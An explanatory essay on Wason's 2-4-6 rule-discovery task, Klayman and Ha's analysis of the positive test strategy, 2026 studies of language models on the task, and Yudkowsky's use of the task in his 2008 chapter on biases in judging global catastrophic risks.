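# The 2-4-6 task, the positive test strategy and untested assumptions about AI risk

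## Wason's 1960 experiment and the first disputes over it

The 2-4-6 task is a psychological experiment on how people test their own guesses. A participant tries to discover a hidden rule by proposing sets of three numbers and hearing whether each set fits. Peter Wason, a psychologist at University College London, introduced the task in 1960. It became a standard demonstration of confirmation bias, a loose name for several ways of favouring an existing belief when seeking or weighing evidence. Writers outside psychology have used the task too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from artificial intelligence, used it in a 2008 chapter on how people judge global catastrophes. Psychologists have argued since 1962 about what the experiment shows.

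*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) describes an experiment in which the experimenter gave each participant the numbers 2, 4, 6 and said that they conformed to a simple rule about how any three numbers relate to each other. The participant then wrote down new sets of three numbers ("triples"), with a reason for choosing each, and after each one the experimenter said whether it conformed. The instructions mentioned no time limit but asked participants to use as few triples as possible and to announce a rule only when they felt "highly confident" of it.

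Suppose the participant thinks, as many did, that the numbers go up in twos. They try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and the experimenter says that both fit the rule. After another success or two they announce their guess, and the experimenter tells them it is wrong. The actual rule is any three numbers in increasing order.

Every triple that goes up in twos also goes up, so a person with this guess could propose such triples indefinitely without hearing "no". Wason deliberately designed the task this way. In earlier experiments by Jerome Bruner and colleagues, people had picked from 81 cards laid out in front of them. Someone who wrongly believed that the concept was "red circles" had only nine red circles to try, and could also see red squares and red crosses, which were reminders of other possibilities. Wason's participants could propose an unlimited number of triples, and had to think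 up each one themselves.

In this task, a hypothesis is a guess about the rule, and further triples can count for or against it. A result falsifies a hypothesis if it shows that the hypothesis is wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper held that scientists should try to falsify their theories, because no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but a single black swan disproves it. Wason wanted to know how far intelligent young adults try to falsify their own hypotheses when nothing about the situation looks scientific.

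### What the 29 students did

Wason tested 29 psychology undergraduates one at a time. A session ended when the student announced the right rule, gave up or went past 45 minutes. Six students were right on their first announcement. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced a rule.

Wason also measured how the students tested their guesses. He compared each triple with the reasons the student had written so far, and counted it as incompatible if it did not fit them. For example, 1, 17, 23 was incompatible for a student who had written "even numbers". The mean ratio of incompatible to compatible triples was 1.79 for the six students whose first announced rule was correct and 0.24 for the 22 whose first was wrong. Fifteen of those 22 did not try a single incompatible triple before announcing. In 18 of the 22 cases, the student's reason for the first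 triple was all or part of the announced rule.

The unsuccessful students also stopped sooner, after an average of 3.68 triples, compared with 8.0 for the successful students. The instructions may partly explain this, since they asked students to use as few triples as possible, which gave them a reason to stop at three or four. The differences are statistically significant, even though one group in each comparison had six people.

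Six of the 29 students (21%, usually rounded to 20% in the later literature) gave the correct rule at their first announcement. That figure excludes many who recovered quickly. Of the 13 students who announced one wrong rule, ten gave the correct rule at their next announcement and the other three announced nothing more, so 16 of the 29 had the answer by their second announcement. Between their two announcements, the ten who corrected themselves got a "no" to 38% of their triples on average, compared with 9% for the nine students whose second announcement was also wrong.

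### Two students, triple by triple

Wason printed six of the records. Number 4 comes from a first-year student aged 19, who needed five announcements and 17 minutes.

| Triple or announcement | Her reason | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | two added each time | yes |
| 14, 16, 18 | even numbers in order of size | yes |
| 20, 22, 24 | the same | yes |
| 1, 3, 5 | two added to the number before | yes |
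| **Rule:** start anywhere and add two each time | | wrong |
| 2, 6, 10 | middle number is the mean of the others | yes |
| 1, 50, 99 | the same | yes |
| **Rule:** the middle number is the mean of the others | | wrong |
| 3, 10, 17 | seven added each time | yes |
| 0, 3, 6 | three added each time | yes |
| **Rule:** neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount | | wrong |
| 12, 8, 4 | the same number subtracted each time | no |
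| **Rule:** add a number, always the same one | | wrong |
| 1, 4, 9 | any three numbers in order of size | yes |
| **Rule:** any three numbers in order of size | | right |

She did more than collect agreement. Her triple 1, 3, 5 had no even numbers, and the "yes" showed that evenness did not matter. But nine of her ten triples have equal steps, and she found the correct rule as soon as she tried unequal ones. Her second, third and fourth rules are nearly the same rule in different words, and Wason could not tell whether she realized this.

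Three other students reworded their rules more blatantly. When told that a rule was wrong, they restated it in new terms before trying another triple. Wason compared this to magical thinking, in which people assume that a failed spell was mispronounced.

Record number 1 comes from a third-year student aged 25, who finished in nine minutes with one announcement. She began with 12, 24, 36, because the last digits were even and rose by two, and then tried 8, 10, 12. Both conformed. Her third triple, 2, 6, 10, used even numbers rising by four. It also conformed, so the steps did not have to be two. She then reversed the order with 6, 4, 2 and got a "no". Next she tried 2, 6, 8, which was still even and ascending but had unequal steps. The "yes" ruled out equal steps, the idea on which the other student spent most of her session. After 8, 54, 98 she dropped even numbers too and tried 1, 17, 23,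 which conformed. She added 1, 18, 23 and 1, 2, 3, then announced "ascending numbers".

Wason's logical point is that the "no" to 6, 4, 2 eliminated none of the narrow rules. Someone who believes that the numbers must go up in twos expects 6, 4, 2 to fail, and so does someone who believes only that they must go up. A rule that is too narrow is refuted only when a triple outside it gets a "yes", as happened with 2, 6, 10 for steps of two, with 2, 6, 8 for equal steps and with 1, 17, 23 for even numbers. To discover that their rule is too narrow, participants therefore have to try triples that it forbids, not just collect "no" answers.

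### Wason's own doubts

Wason considered other explanations for the 13 students who announced one wrong rule. They might have announced something just to get out of the room, but he thought this unlikely because they seemed highly motivated and were surprised to be wrong. He allowed that they might have mistaken the task for a number-series puzzle like those in intelligence tests, where only one continuation counts as right, and that they might have thought "increasing numbers" too trivial to consider. He argued that their failure to name the rule was beside the point, because they had adopted a way of testing that made it hard to reach.

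Neither explanation works well for the nine who announced a wrong rule at least twice, since they had already learned that a wrong announcement did not end the session and that more than one rule could fit. Wason suggested that they may not have known how to falsify a rule, or may have known how but still preferred a straight answer from the experimenter. He called the second possibility "rather remote" because elimination is easy. That dismissal seems too hasty. A wrong announcement brought no penalty beyond slight embarrassment, and announcing a rule told the student definitely whether it was right, which no single triple could do, so using announcements as tests was fairly sensible in this task.

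But the habit is a poor one outside the laboratory because, as Wason wrote, "In real life there is no authority to pronounce judgement on inferences". The ten students who recovered from a wrong answer did so after an experimenter who knew the right one told them they were wrong.

### Wetherick's objection

The psychologist N. E. Wetherick published the first attack on the task in 1962. According to Evans and Johnson-Laird's (2003) obituary, *Peter Wason (1924–2003)*, he charged that it tricked and misled the people who took it. The example is misleading because, out of all the increasing triples available, the experimenter picks one whose numbers are even and evenly spaced, and people reasonably assume that these features are there for a reason.

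Later experiments support Wetherick on this. *Contrast-Class Cues and Dual Goal Facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 Task* (Gale and Ball, 2005) describes one such study, *When Participants Are Not Misled They Are Not so Bad After All*, by Van der Henst, Rossi and Schroyens. Participants were less prone than usual to form overly narrow hypotheses when they believed that chance had produced the regularities in the example.

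Wason replied in 1968 that he had always been less interested in whether people found the rule than in "how they behaved when their hypotheses had been corroborated by confirming evidence". In a follow-up study he asked people who had announced a wrong rule, "if you were wrong, how could you find out?" Most said they would keep producing triples that fitted their hypothesis. Their answers are better evidence for his view than the 21%, because they do not depend on where the hypothesis came from. Wetherick's objection explains why people start with a rule that is too narrow, but not why they fail to discover that it is. Gale and Ball make the same complaint about the later work on misleading examples.

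Farris and Revlin (1989), in *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, offered a different defence of the participants. They argued that a person who believes the rule is "even numbers" may temporarily suppose that this is false, try "odd numbers" instead and propose 3, 5, 7. Because the triple fits the reason given for it, an experimenter may record another attempt at confirmation, although a "yes" would refute the original belief. Student number 1 worked in much this way. Her reasons always described the triple she was proposing, and she made progress by changing the description. The argument is a weaker defence of the 15 students who never departed from their earlier reasons.

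### DAX and MED

Telling people to look for disconfirmation is a weak remedy. Gorman, Stafford and Gorman (1987), in *Disconfirmation and Dual Hypotheses on a More Difficult Version of Wason's 2–4–6 Task*, used an even broader rule, "three different numbers", and told some participants to try to disconfirm their guesses. Those participants proposed more triples that conflicted with their hypotheses, but they did not find the rule significantly more often than the other participants.

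Success rose far more when the experimenter posed the problem differently. Tweney, Doherty and colleagues (1980), in *Strategies of rule discovery in an inference task*, told people that there were two rules to discover. Triples that fit the first were called DAX, with 2, 4, 6 as an example, and triples that fit the second were called MED. DAX was Wason's original rule and MED covered every other triple, so the labels gave participants the same information as "yes" and "no". About 60% of participants found the increasing-numbers rule at their first announcement, roughly three times the usual rate.

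People succeeded in this version by treating DAX and MED as two hypotheses and looking for examples of each, rather than by following Popper more closely. Klayman and Ha (1987) named this habit the positive test strategy. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, they point out that people in this version made even fewer tests of cases they expected to fall outside the rule in question. A person who thinks that DAX means equal steps will probably think that MED means unequal steps. They propose 2, 4, 7 as an example of MED, and the experimenter answers "DAX", which falsifies their hypothesis about DAX.

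In *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2–4–6 task*, Gale and Ball (2006) labelled the two rules "fits" and "does not fit" for some participants, and success still rose, so the new names were not essential. Exactly why a second rule helps remains in dispute. In their 2005 experiment, Gale and Ball gave everyone two rules and exactly ten triples, and varied only the example of MED. Seventeen of the 23 people given 6, 4, 2 found the DAX rule, compared with 4 of the 20 given 4, 4, 4, which was no better than in Wason's original experiment. Of the 33 people who produced a descending triple, 21 solved the problem, while none of the other ten did.

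This is surprising given Wason's logic, because the answer to a descending triple eliminates none of the narrow rules. Gale and Ball propose that the contrast between 2, 4, 6 and 6, 4, 2 makes people notice that direction matters. People have to think of "increasing" as a possible rule before they can test whether it is enough by itself.

### Later success rates

The low rate on the standard task has held up well. Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025), in *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, cite six studies from 1960 to 2005 for a figure of about 20% correct at the first attempt. The rate changes when the setting does. Vallee-Tourangeau and New (1998), in *Rational Hypothesis-Testing Strategies in a Rule Discovery Task*, kept Wason's rule but turned the numbers into doses of three chemicals. When a "yes" meant a dead plague rat, which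 was welcome, 8 of 31 people found the rule. When a "yes" meant that a treatment had killed an elephant calf, 16 of 31 found it. This second group had a reason to want "no" answers, and 62% of their triples got one, compared with 33% in the first group. They also tried more triples, 12.3 on average compared with 7.5.

Branchini and colleagues tested 180 people and allowed each three announcements. In the untrained group of 60, 37% found the rule, a lower share than Wason's students had reached with two announcements. A second group learned to list the properties of the example one by one and did no better, at 38%. A third group learned to list each property together with its opposite and to build triples from the opposites, and 78% of them found the rule. They tested fewer triples before each announcement than the untrained group, so the gain cannot have come from persistence alone. They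 also tried a descending triple sooner.

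## Klayman and Ha's 1987 account of when positive tests mislead

Wason's students mostly proposed triples that fitted their own guesses, and he took this as a failure to seek disconfirmation. Klayman and Ha replied that "seeking disconfirmation" can mean two things. People can test cases that they expect to lack the property, as when someone who thinks the rule is steps of two proposes 2, 4, 7. Or they can test the cases most likely to prove them wrong, whether or not they expect those cases to have the property. Popper recommended the second, but Wason measured the first by counting triples that didn't fit the student's guess. The two coincide in the 2-4-6 task, so the difference was easy to miss, and Klayman and Ha think it confused the 1962 dispute between Wason and Wetherick.

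Outside the task, positive tests can be the only ones that expose a mistaken hypothesis. Klayman and Ha imagine a manufacturer who believes that television commercials are the way to sell a product, when in fact only prime-time commercials work. The manufacturer could try radio and magazine advertisements, expecting them to fail, and they would fail every time. The manufacturer would discover the mistake only by running more television commercials, expecting them to succeed, and seeing the late-night ones fail.

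### Five relations between a guess and the truth

The hypothesised set, H, contains the cases that a hypothesis picks out, and the target set, T, contains the cases that really have the property. In Wason's task, H contains every triple that fits the participant's guess, and T contains every triple that fits the experimenter's rule. A positive test examines a case inside H, and a negative test examines one outside it.

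Both kinds can falsify. A positive test does so when the answer is "no", because the hypothesis has let in a case that does not belong (a false positive). A negative test does so when the answer is "yes", because the hypothesis has left out a case that does belong (a false negative). Whether any such cases exist depends on how H and T relate. For a participant who guesses "the numbers go up in twos", there are five possibilities:

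| Relation | True rule | Positive tests | Negative tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| H inside T | increasing numbers | never falsify | can falsify: 2, 4, 7 gets a "yes" |
| H and T overlap | three even numbers | can falsify: 1, 3, 5 gets a "no" | can falsify: 4, 6, 2 gets a "yes" |
| H surrounds T | consecutive even numbers, going up | can falsify: 1, 3, 5 gets a "no" | never falsify |
| H and T disjoint | decreasing numbers | always falsify: 8, 10, 12 gets a "no" | can falsify: 6, 4, 2 gets a "yes" |
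| H identical to T | numbers going up in twos | never falsify | never falsify |

In Wason's task, H lies inside T. A participant in the task who makes only positive tests hears "yes" every time, just as they would if their guess were right. Someone who makes only negative tests cannot tell a correct guess from one that is too broad. The disjoint case cannot arise in Wason's task, because the experimenter starts by giving participants one triple that fits the rule.

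### How often each kind of test falsifies

People rarely know which of the five situations they are in. Klayman and Ha therefore asked which kind of test is more likely to expose a wrong hypothesis on average, and found that the answer depends on the sizes of the two sets. Four quantities matter:

- p(t) is the share of all cases that are in T.
- p(h) is the share of all cases that are in H.
- z+ is the false-positive rate, p(not t | h): the chance that a case inside H turns out to lack the property.
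- z− is the false-negative rate, p(t | not h): the chance that a case outside H turns out to have it.

If the tester picks cases at random, z+ is the chance that a positive test falsifies the hypothesis and z− is the chance that a negative test does. The two rates are connected, because every member of T lies either inside H or outside it:

p(t) = p(h) × (1 − z+) + (1 − p(h)) × z−

Solving for z+ gives

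z+ = 1 − p(t)/p(h) + z− × (1 − p(h))/p(h)

If H and T are the same size, p(t)/p(h) equals 1 and the first two terms cancel. That leaves

z+ = z− × (1 − p(t))/p(t)

The fraction is greater than 1 whenever fewer than half of all cases have the property. So if the property is fairly rare and the hypothesis covers about as many cases as have it, positive tests falsify the hypothesis more often than negative tests do.

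In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have a disease. A doctor's hypothesis, H, also picks out 100 patients, 55 of whom have it. H therefore wrongly includes 45 healthy patients and misses 45 sick ones. A positive test checks one of the 100 patients in H and has a 45% chance of finding a mistake. A negative test checks one of the other 900 and has a 5% chance, because the same number of mistakes is spread among far more patients. The ratio is nine to one, which matches the formula (0.9/0.1).

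Wason's task meets the condition that the property be a minority one, but not the condition that H and T be equal in size. Of the 1,000,000 ordered triples of whole numbers from 1 to 100, only 161,700, or about one in six, satisfy "increasing numbers", even though the rule sounds very broad. Just 96 go up in twos, so H is more than a thousand times smaller than T. Because H also lies wholly inside T, z+ is zero, while a negative test chosen at random falsifies H about 16% of the time.

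How reassuring the formula is depends on how often real hypotheses cover about as many cases as the target set. Klayman and Ha argue that people will not put much faith in a hypothesis that greatly over-predicts or under-predicts, and that it is usually easier to estimate how many people have schizophrenia than to work out what causes it. Their argument is plausible for schizophrenia, because people have counted the cases, but much less plausible where nobody has a decent estimate of p(t). Wason's students, for example, had no reason to suspect that their guess covered less than a thousandth of the target set.

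The evidence for rarity is better. McKenzie's *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation* reports experiments in which people tended to phrase "if–then" hypotheses in terms of rare events. For example, people look for the causes of plane crashes more than for the causes of normal flights.

### Target tests

A tester can also run a target test, which starts from a case whose outcome is already known and checks whether the hypothesis would have predicted it. The doctor could take the 100 patients who have the disease and check how many the hypothesis picks out. It misses 45, so each of these tests has a 45% chance of exposing a missed case. A negative test can also expose one of these 45 patients, but has only a 5% chance of doing so. Starting from the 900 healthy patients is just as inefficient, since only 45 of them are in H.

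In Klayman and Ha's full sense, the positive test strategy includes examining both cases that one expects to have the property and cases that one knows to have it. Examining the expected cases finds false positives, and examining the known cases finds false negatives. Meteorologists who study tornadoes do both when they go to places where conditions seem right for a tornado and to places where someone has sighted one.

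Wason's participants could use only the first habit. If the experimenter had given them increasing triples drawn at random from the numbers 1 to 100, more than 99.9% of the triples would have refuted "going up in twos". Instead they got one known case, 2, 4, 6, which fitted their guess because they had based the guess on it. Target tests are good at exposing a hypothesis that is too narrow, but they need known cases that did not come from the hypothesis, and there are none for an event that has never happened.

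### A good default with known failures

Klayman and Ha conclude that people default to the positive test strategy when they have no specific information about which tests matter, or when a cleverer plan would take too much effort, and that this often serves them well. The strategy may also suit their goals. An employer who mainly wants to avoid hiring incompetent people should check on those who looked competent. But doctors dealing with a dangerous infectious disease have more reason to re-examine people who tested negative, because a missed case does more harm than an unnecessary treatment.

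Sometimes only half of the positive test strategy is available. A university that admits the applicants it expects to succeed can see how they do, but it never learns how the rejected ones would have done. It sees its false positives but not its false negatives, so its standards can gradually become too narrow without anyone noticing.

A positive test can also be nearly worthless because almost any answer would fit the hypothesis. In experiments by the psychologists Mark Snyder and William Swann, people testing whether someone was an extrovert tended to choose questions like "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?" Introverts and extroverts answer this in much the same way. Klayman and Ha blame the choice of question rather than positive testing itself, since "Are you shy?" is a positive test for introversion and is reasonably informative.

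Real evidence is also noisy. Even the best available hypothesis makes some wrong predictions, so one failure does not settle the matter. For this situation Klayman and Ha calculate how far a test should be expected to move the tester's belief, in either direction. For a positive test the answer is

2 × (z+ − e+) × p

where p is the tester's current probability that the hypothesis is the best available and e+ is the false-positive rate that even the best hypothesis would have. Here z+ is the tester's own overall estimate of the chance of failure. Suppose that p is 50%, z+ is 20% and e+ is 10%. A failure should lower the tester's confidence from 50% to 25%, and a success should raise it to about 56%. Failures are a quarter as common as successes but move belief four times as far, so each contributes five percentage points to an expected movement of ten. If z+ and e+ are equal, the test teaches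 nothing, however many successes it produces.

McKenzie, crediting Klayman, argues that Wason's participants went wrong in how they evaluated their results, not in making positive tests. A student who had heard "yes" to four triples rising in twos had decent evidence that the guess was not too broad, but none that it was not too narrow. Had students allowed for this, they could have kept making positive tests and been less confident in their guesses. That seems right, although lower confidence alone would not have led them to the rule.

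Klayman and Ha's formula deals with one hypothesis at a time. *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy* (Navarro and Perfors, 2011) extended the argument to a learner looking for the right rule among many. If the learner has all the candidates in mind, positive testing has no special advantage. The best question is one for which half of the remaining candidates predict a "yes", since either answer then eliminates half. With 32 equally likely candidates, such a question yields one bit of information, while one for which only a single candidate predicts a "yes" yields about 0.2 bits.

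People usually have only a few candidate rules in mind. Suppose each of the 32 rules covers 10% of cases. A case chosen at random fits 3.2 of them on average. If the learner instead chooses a case that fits the one rule they have thought of, the average rises to 4.1, which is closer to the ideal of 16. Positive testing therefore helps as long as the rules cover less than half of the cases on average, though it helps only a little in this example. As the learner eliminates rules and has more of the remaining ones in mind, the advantage shrinks and it becomes better to choose cases that fit half of the remaining rules.

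In its simplest form, the calculation assumes that whether a case fits one rule is independent of whether it fits another. This assumption is badly wrong in Wason's task. The triple 8, 10, 12 fits "going up in twos", "equal steps", "even numbers" and "increasing numbers", so a "yes" eliminates none of these obvious candidates.

### Language models on the 2-4-6 task

Two studies from 2026 gave versions of the task to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept Wason's number triples but varied the rule. Each starting triple fitted four rules, any of which could be the hidden one. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". For 45 rounds, the model alternated between stating a guess and testing a triple. The feedback showed whether each triple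 fitted the hidden rule, but never whether a guess was right.

The study counts eleven models, but it counts three sizes of Qwen3 (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) twice, with and without a mode that generates reasoning before the answer. The study tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct without such reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B with it. Newer models have since overtaken all of these. With plain instructions, success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

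Jhaveri and colleagues then borrowed two methods from the human experiments. In one prompt, they told the model to pick a feature of the example and try a triple with the opposite feature, as in the training by Branchini and colleagues. In the other, they asked it for two rules, DAX and MED. On average, the prompts raised rule discovery from 42% to 56% in the six runs with reasoning, and from about 32% to 39% across all eleven runs. In the five runs without reasoning, the prompt about opposites raised success from 19% to 25%, but the DAX and MED prompt lowered it to 13%.

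The prompts generally made the models test more triples that were incompatible with their guesses, and models that did this more tended to succeed more. But this cannot fully explain the gains, because with reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41% while its ratio of incompatible to compatible triples fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The prompt about opposites also included instructions for interpreting the answers (if the reversed triple still fits, the feature is probably irrelevant), so its gain may come partly from better interpretation.

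In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) criticise the study for leaving Klayman and Ha's framework out of its design, because it neither drew its starting triples from a narrower rule inside the hidden one nor tracked how each guess related to the hidden rule. The first complaint is too strong, since every starting triple also satisfied three other rules. The second is fair. Suppose the hidden rule is "all prime numbers", the starting triple is 97, 67, 37 and the model guesses "decreasing numbers". If it tries 90, 60, 30, the answer is "no", which disproves the guess, yet the scoring counts this triple as a sign of confirmation bias. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that a compatible test can falsify a guess, but say they followed Wason because their hidden rules are generally broad.

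FalsifyBench uses categories of things instead of numbers, partly because language models' training data very likely includes the 2, 4, 6 example. The player might see "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", which are all vertebrates, when the hidden category is "animal". A player who guesses "vertebrates" and tests only more vertebrates will always be told that they conform. Testing a spider, a snail and an ant would show that the guess is too narrow, because they conform too. All 100 games start this way, so that the natural first guess puts H inside T. The player has 20 turns to test triples or announce an answer.

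Twelve models played:

- from OpenAI, GPT-5.2-Chat, GPT-5-Mini, GPT-5-Nano, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B
- from other developers, DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3.5-9B, MiniMax-M2.5, Llama-4-Maverick, Mistral-Small-24B, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-5

These models also have newer successors. GPT-5.2-Chat solved the most games, 75%, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 68%. GPT-5-Nano solved 12%. Models that made a larger share of positive tests tended to solve fewer games (the rank correlation was −0.78, where −1 would mean that the two orderings were exact opposites). Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66% to 82% for the models that do not reason before answering.

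This is what Klayman and Ha's analysis predicts when H lies inside T, and Bertolazzi and colleagues do not claim that negative tests are always better. The same pattern appears within models, so it is not simply that stronger models test differently. For example, 20% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive in the games it won, compared with 50% in the games it lost. Difficulty may explain some of that gap, because "Artifact" was by far the hardest category to find and also the one where the models used the highest share of positive tests.

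Many of the lost games had a different problem, which was that the players moved to guesses that only partly overlapped the hidden category. These guesses were often about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one guess about the words themselves in 92% of the games it lost. A negative test can refute such a guess, but the player still has to think of the correct category, such as "artifact".

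## Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and what it warns against

Two decades after Klayman and Ha's analysis, Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* used the 2-4-6 task to introduce a warning about how researchers check their conclusions on catastrophe. It appeared in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, and Yudkowsky's draft of August 2006 already has nearly the same passage on the task. The chapter covers catastrophe in general and mentions artificial intelligence alongside asteroids, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and physics disasters. Artificial intelligence also has a separate chapter in the book. Yudkowsky starts from the premise that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, so "if the Earth is destroyed, it will probably be by mistake". He therefore goes through ten topics in the psychology of error, including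 confirmation bias.

### From number rules to unwelcome conclusions

Yudkowsky describes Wason's experiment in two paragraphs and leaves out the students who went on to find the right rule after announcing a wrong one. He calls the task a "cold" case of confirmation bias because the students have no emotional stake in the rule. In a "hot" case, such as a political argument, people care about the answer. He writes that hot biases are larger and more resistant to change, but cites no study that compares the two.

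He describes the hot kind using a distinction from the psychologist Thomas Gilovich. People who dislike a conclusion ask whether the evidence compels them to accept it, while people who like it ask only whether the evidence allows them to. Disconfirmation bias, or motivated scepticism, is this habit of examining unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence. Yudkowsky thinks it is especially destructive for two reasons. Two people can disagree more after seeing the same evidence, because each accepts only the evidence that favours their own view. And people who know more ways to find fault with an argument may change their minds more slowly, if they look for faults only in arguments they dislike.

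His evidence comes from two political scientists at Stony Brook University, whose work he cites from a conference paper of 2000. In the published version, Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, report two experiments in which students read arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. They tested six hypotheses:

- **Prior attitude effect:** people with strong feelings on an issue rate arguments for their own side as better, even when the experimenter encourages them to be objective.
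- **Disconfirmation bias:** they spend more time and effort attacking opposing arguments.
- **Confirmation bias:** when they can choose what to read, they choose their own side.
- **Attitude polarization:** a balanced set of arguments makes their views more extreme.
- **Attitude strength effect:** all of this is worse in people with stronger attitudes.
- **Sophistication effect:** it is also worse in people who know more about politics, because they have more ammunition.

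Yudkowsky reports that the experiments confirmed all six predictions, and he anticipates the objection that the experimenters just found what they expected to find. He writes that if readers react this way, he has harmed them by teaching them about confirmation bias, because they now have one more way to dismiss evidence.

He also cites a small study by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, who asked 24 colleagues choosing between two job offers how likely they were to take each one. The colleagues gave their favourite a 66% chance on average, yet 23 of the 24 took it. Yudkowsky concludes that people have usually decided by the time they can guess what they will decide, "in questions of choice, as in questions of fact". The study supports this only for questions of choice, because the colleagues were predicting their own behaviour. Someone who knows they lean towards one answer to a physics question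 can still give it up when the calculation comes out differently.

### The warning

In computer security, a "trusted system" is one that can cause a failure if it is untrustworthy. Yudkowsky applies the term to papers that argue a global catastrophe is impossible, has a particular annual probability, or can be managed with a particular strategy. Anyone who relies on such a paper trusts that its authors could have given up a comfortable conclusion for an uncomfortable one, and that they did not unconsciously check their equations more closely when the results were unwelcome.

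Uneven checking can distort a whole literature without anyone making a bad argument. Suppose 40 draft papers wrongly find a catastrophe possible, another 40 wrongly find it impossible, and each round of checking catches half of the remaining errors. If the authors check the reassuring drafts once and the alarming drafts twice, 20 false reassurances survive and only 10 false alarms. Every check was sound, and a reader of the published papers would find nothing wrong with the corrections. The remedy is to check the reassuring drafts twice as well.

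Later, while discussing why so few people act on such risks, Yudkowsky suggests that because extinction is unpleasant, people may look for arguments that it will not happen "without an equally frantic search for reasons why we would" go extinct. These people search less hard for arguments on one side, whereas the authors in his warning make their mistake when checking ideas they already have.

He also quotes the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff on a kind of under-testing that needs no motive. When people look back at a past event, they implicitly test the beliefs they use to anticipate the future. This is a target test, but knowing the outcome spoils it. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas and say how probable each of four outcomes had been. Students who were told that one of the outcomes was the true one rated it substantially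 more probable than the other students did. People who misremember surprises in this way subject their beliefs to what Fischhoff calls "inordinately weak tests" and find little reason to change them. So even where past disasters supply the known cases that target tests need, people have to work out what they would have predicted without knowing the outcome.

Yudkowsky warns that if a mere suggestion of danger is enough to shut down a project, or if no calculation can ever outweigh it, then "no scientist will ever again make a suggestion", which he considers worse. He admits that he does not know how to solve this. The worry is serious because nobody can test a danger that nobody has mentioned. He recommends only that people who estimate such risks learn about biases, especially disconfirmation bias, and look for them in their own reasoning first. He says he avoids discussing research on overconfidence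 with people until he has given them this warning, because it is so tempting to use the research only against opponents.

### What the chapter leaves out

Yudkowsky cites Wason and writes that, contrary to Popper's advice, Wason's participants "try to confirm their hypotheses rather than falsifying them". Klayman and Ha had criticised this reading because a positive test can also falsify a hypothesis. Yudkowsky does not cite them and never uses the term "positive test strategy".

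The omission matters because a reader could conclude that the cure is to examine cases where one expects a "no". One of the chapter's examples shows why this is bad advice. Someone who believes that dams and levees reduce flood damage should look at rivers that have them, which is a positive test, because studying rivers without them would not expose the mistake. Yudkowsky cites research on rivers with dams and levees that found floods became rarer but so much more costly that average yearly damage rose.

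Yudkowsky came closer to Klayman and Ha's view between drafting the chapter and its publication. *Positive Bias* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a blog post published on 28 August, argues that the habit of testing positive examples "ought to be distinguished" from the wish to preserve a belief. He prefers to call the habit "positive bias" and notes that people test this way without any emotional attachment. The published chapter does not distinguish the two. The post does not mention Klayman and Ha, and it still treats positive testing as a defect of human instinct rather than as a reasonable default that sometimes fails.

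The post's opening example is more complicated than its moral. A student tries 4, 6, 2 and gets a "no", then gets a "yes" to 4, 6, 8 and to 10, 12, 14, and writes down a rule. If the student's guess is that the numbers go up in twos, 4, 6, 2 is a negative test, so this student did try a triple that doesn't fit the guess. The test didn't help because only a "yes" to such a triple can show that a guess is too narrow. The triple that *Positive Bias* recommends, 20, 23, 26, would have received a "yes".

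The post then discusses phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released. The theory could explain why a flame in a closed box went out, but it could have explained equally well why the flame stayed lit. A theory that fits every outcome will survive any test, positive or negative, so the fault here is in the theory and not in the choice of cases.

One of the first readers to comment on *Positive Bias* independently worked out part of Klayman and Ha's argument. Suppose the true rule is that the third number is the sum of the first two, and someone guesses that it is the first minus the second. The positive test 4, 6, −2 gets a "no", which refutes the guess. The negative test 4, 6, 8 also gets a "no", but the person learns nothing from it. The reader concluded that the participants' mistake, if they made one, was in their assumptions about the possible rules.

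### From number rules to motivated experts

The 2-4-6 task and political argument involve different errors, although Yudkowsky makes them sound like the same one by calling the first "cold" and the second "hot". Wason's students chose uninformative triples but believed every answer they got. The authors described in the warning may have informative calculations and go wrong by accepting some of them too easily. A person can make either error without the other, so the 2-4-6 task gives the warning very little support. Nearly all of its support has to come from research like Taber and Lodge's.

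Feelings can also improve testing. In the chemical-dose version of the task, people found the rule more often when a "yes" was bad news. They disliked a particular answer but were not attached to a particular hypothesis, and the dislike led them to try triples they might otherwise have skipped. Similarly, a researcher who fears an accident may test a safety claim harder than an indifferent one.

Taber and Lodge's participants were also students rather than experts. They were judging other people's arguments about public policy, whereas physicists have specialist training and colleagues who can redo the calculation. Yudkowsky cites evidence that experts can be badly overconfident. Seven geotechnical engineers each gave a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the height at which an embankment would fail, and none of the ranges contained it. This is evidence of overconfidence,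 but nothing suggests that the engineers wanted a particular answer.

Hardwicke and colleagues (2021) provide more relevant evidence. They examined how researchers cited a study after a replication had strongly contradicted it, and found that the contradiction did not necessarily lead to a correction. Among the articles that cited the replication and still cited the original favourably, only about half explicitly defended the original. This is consistent with motivated scepticism, but also with haste and copied references.

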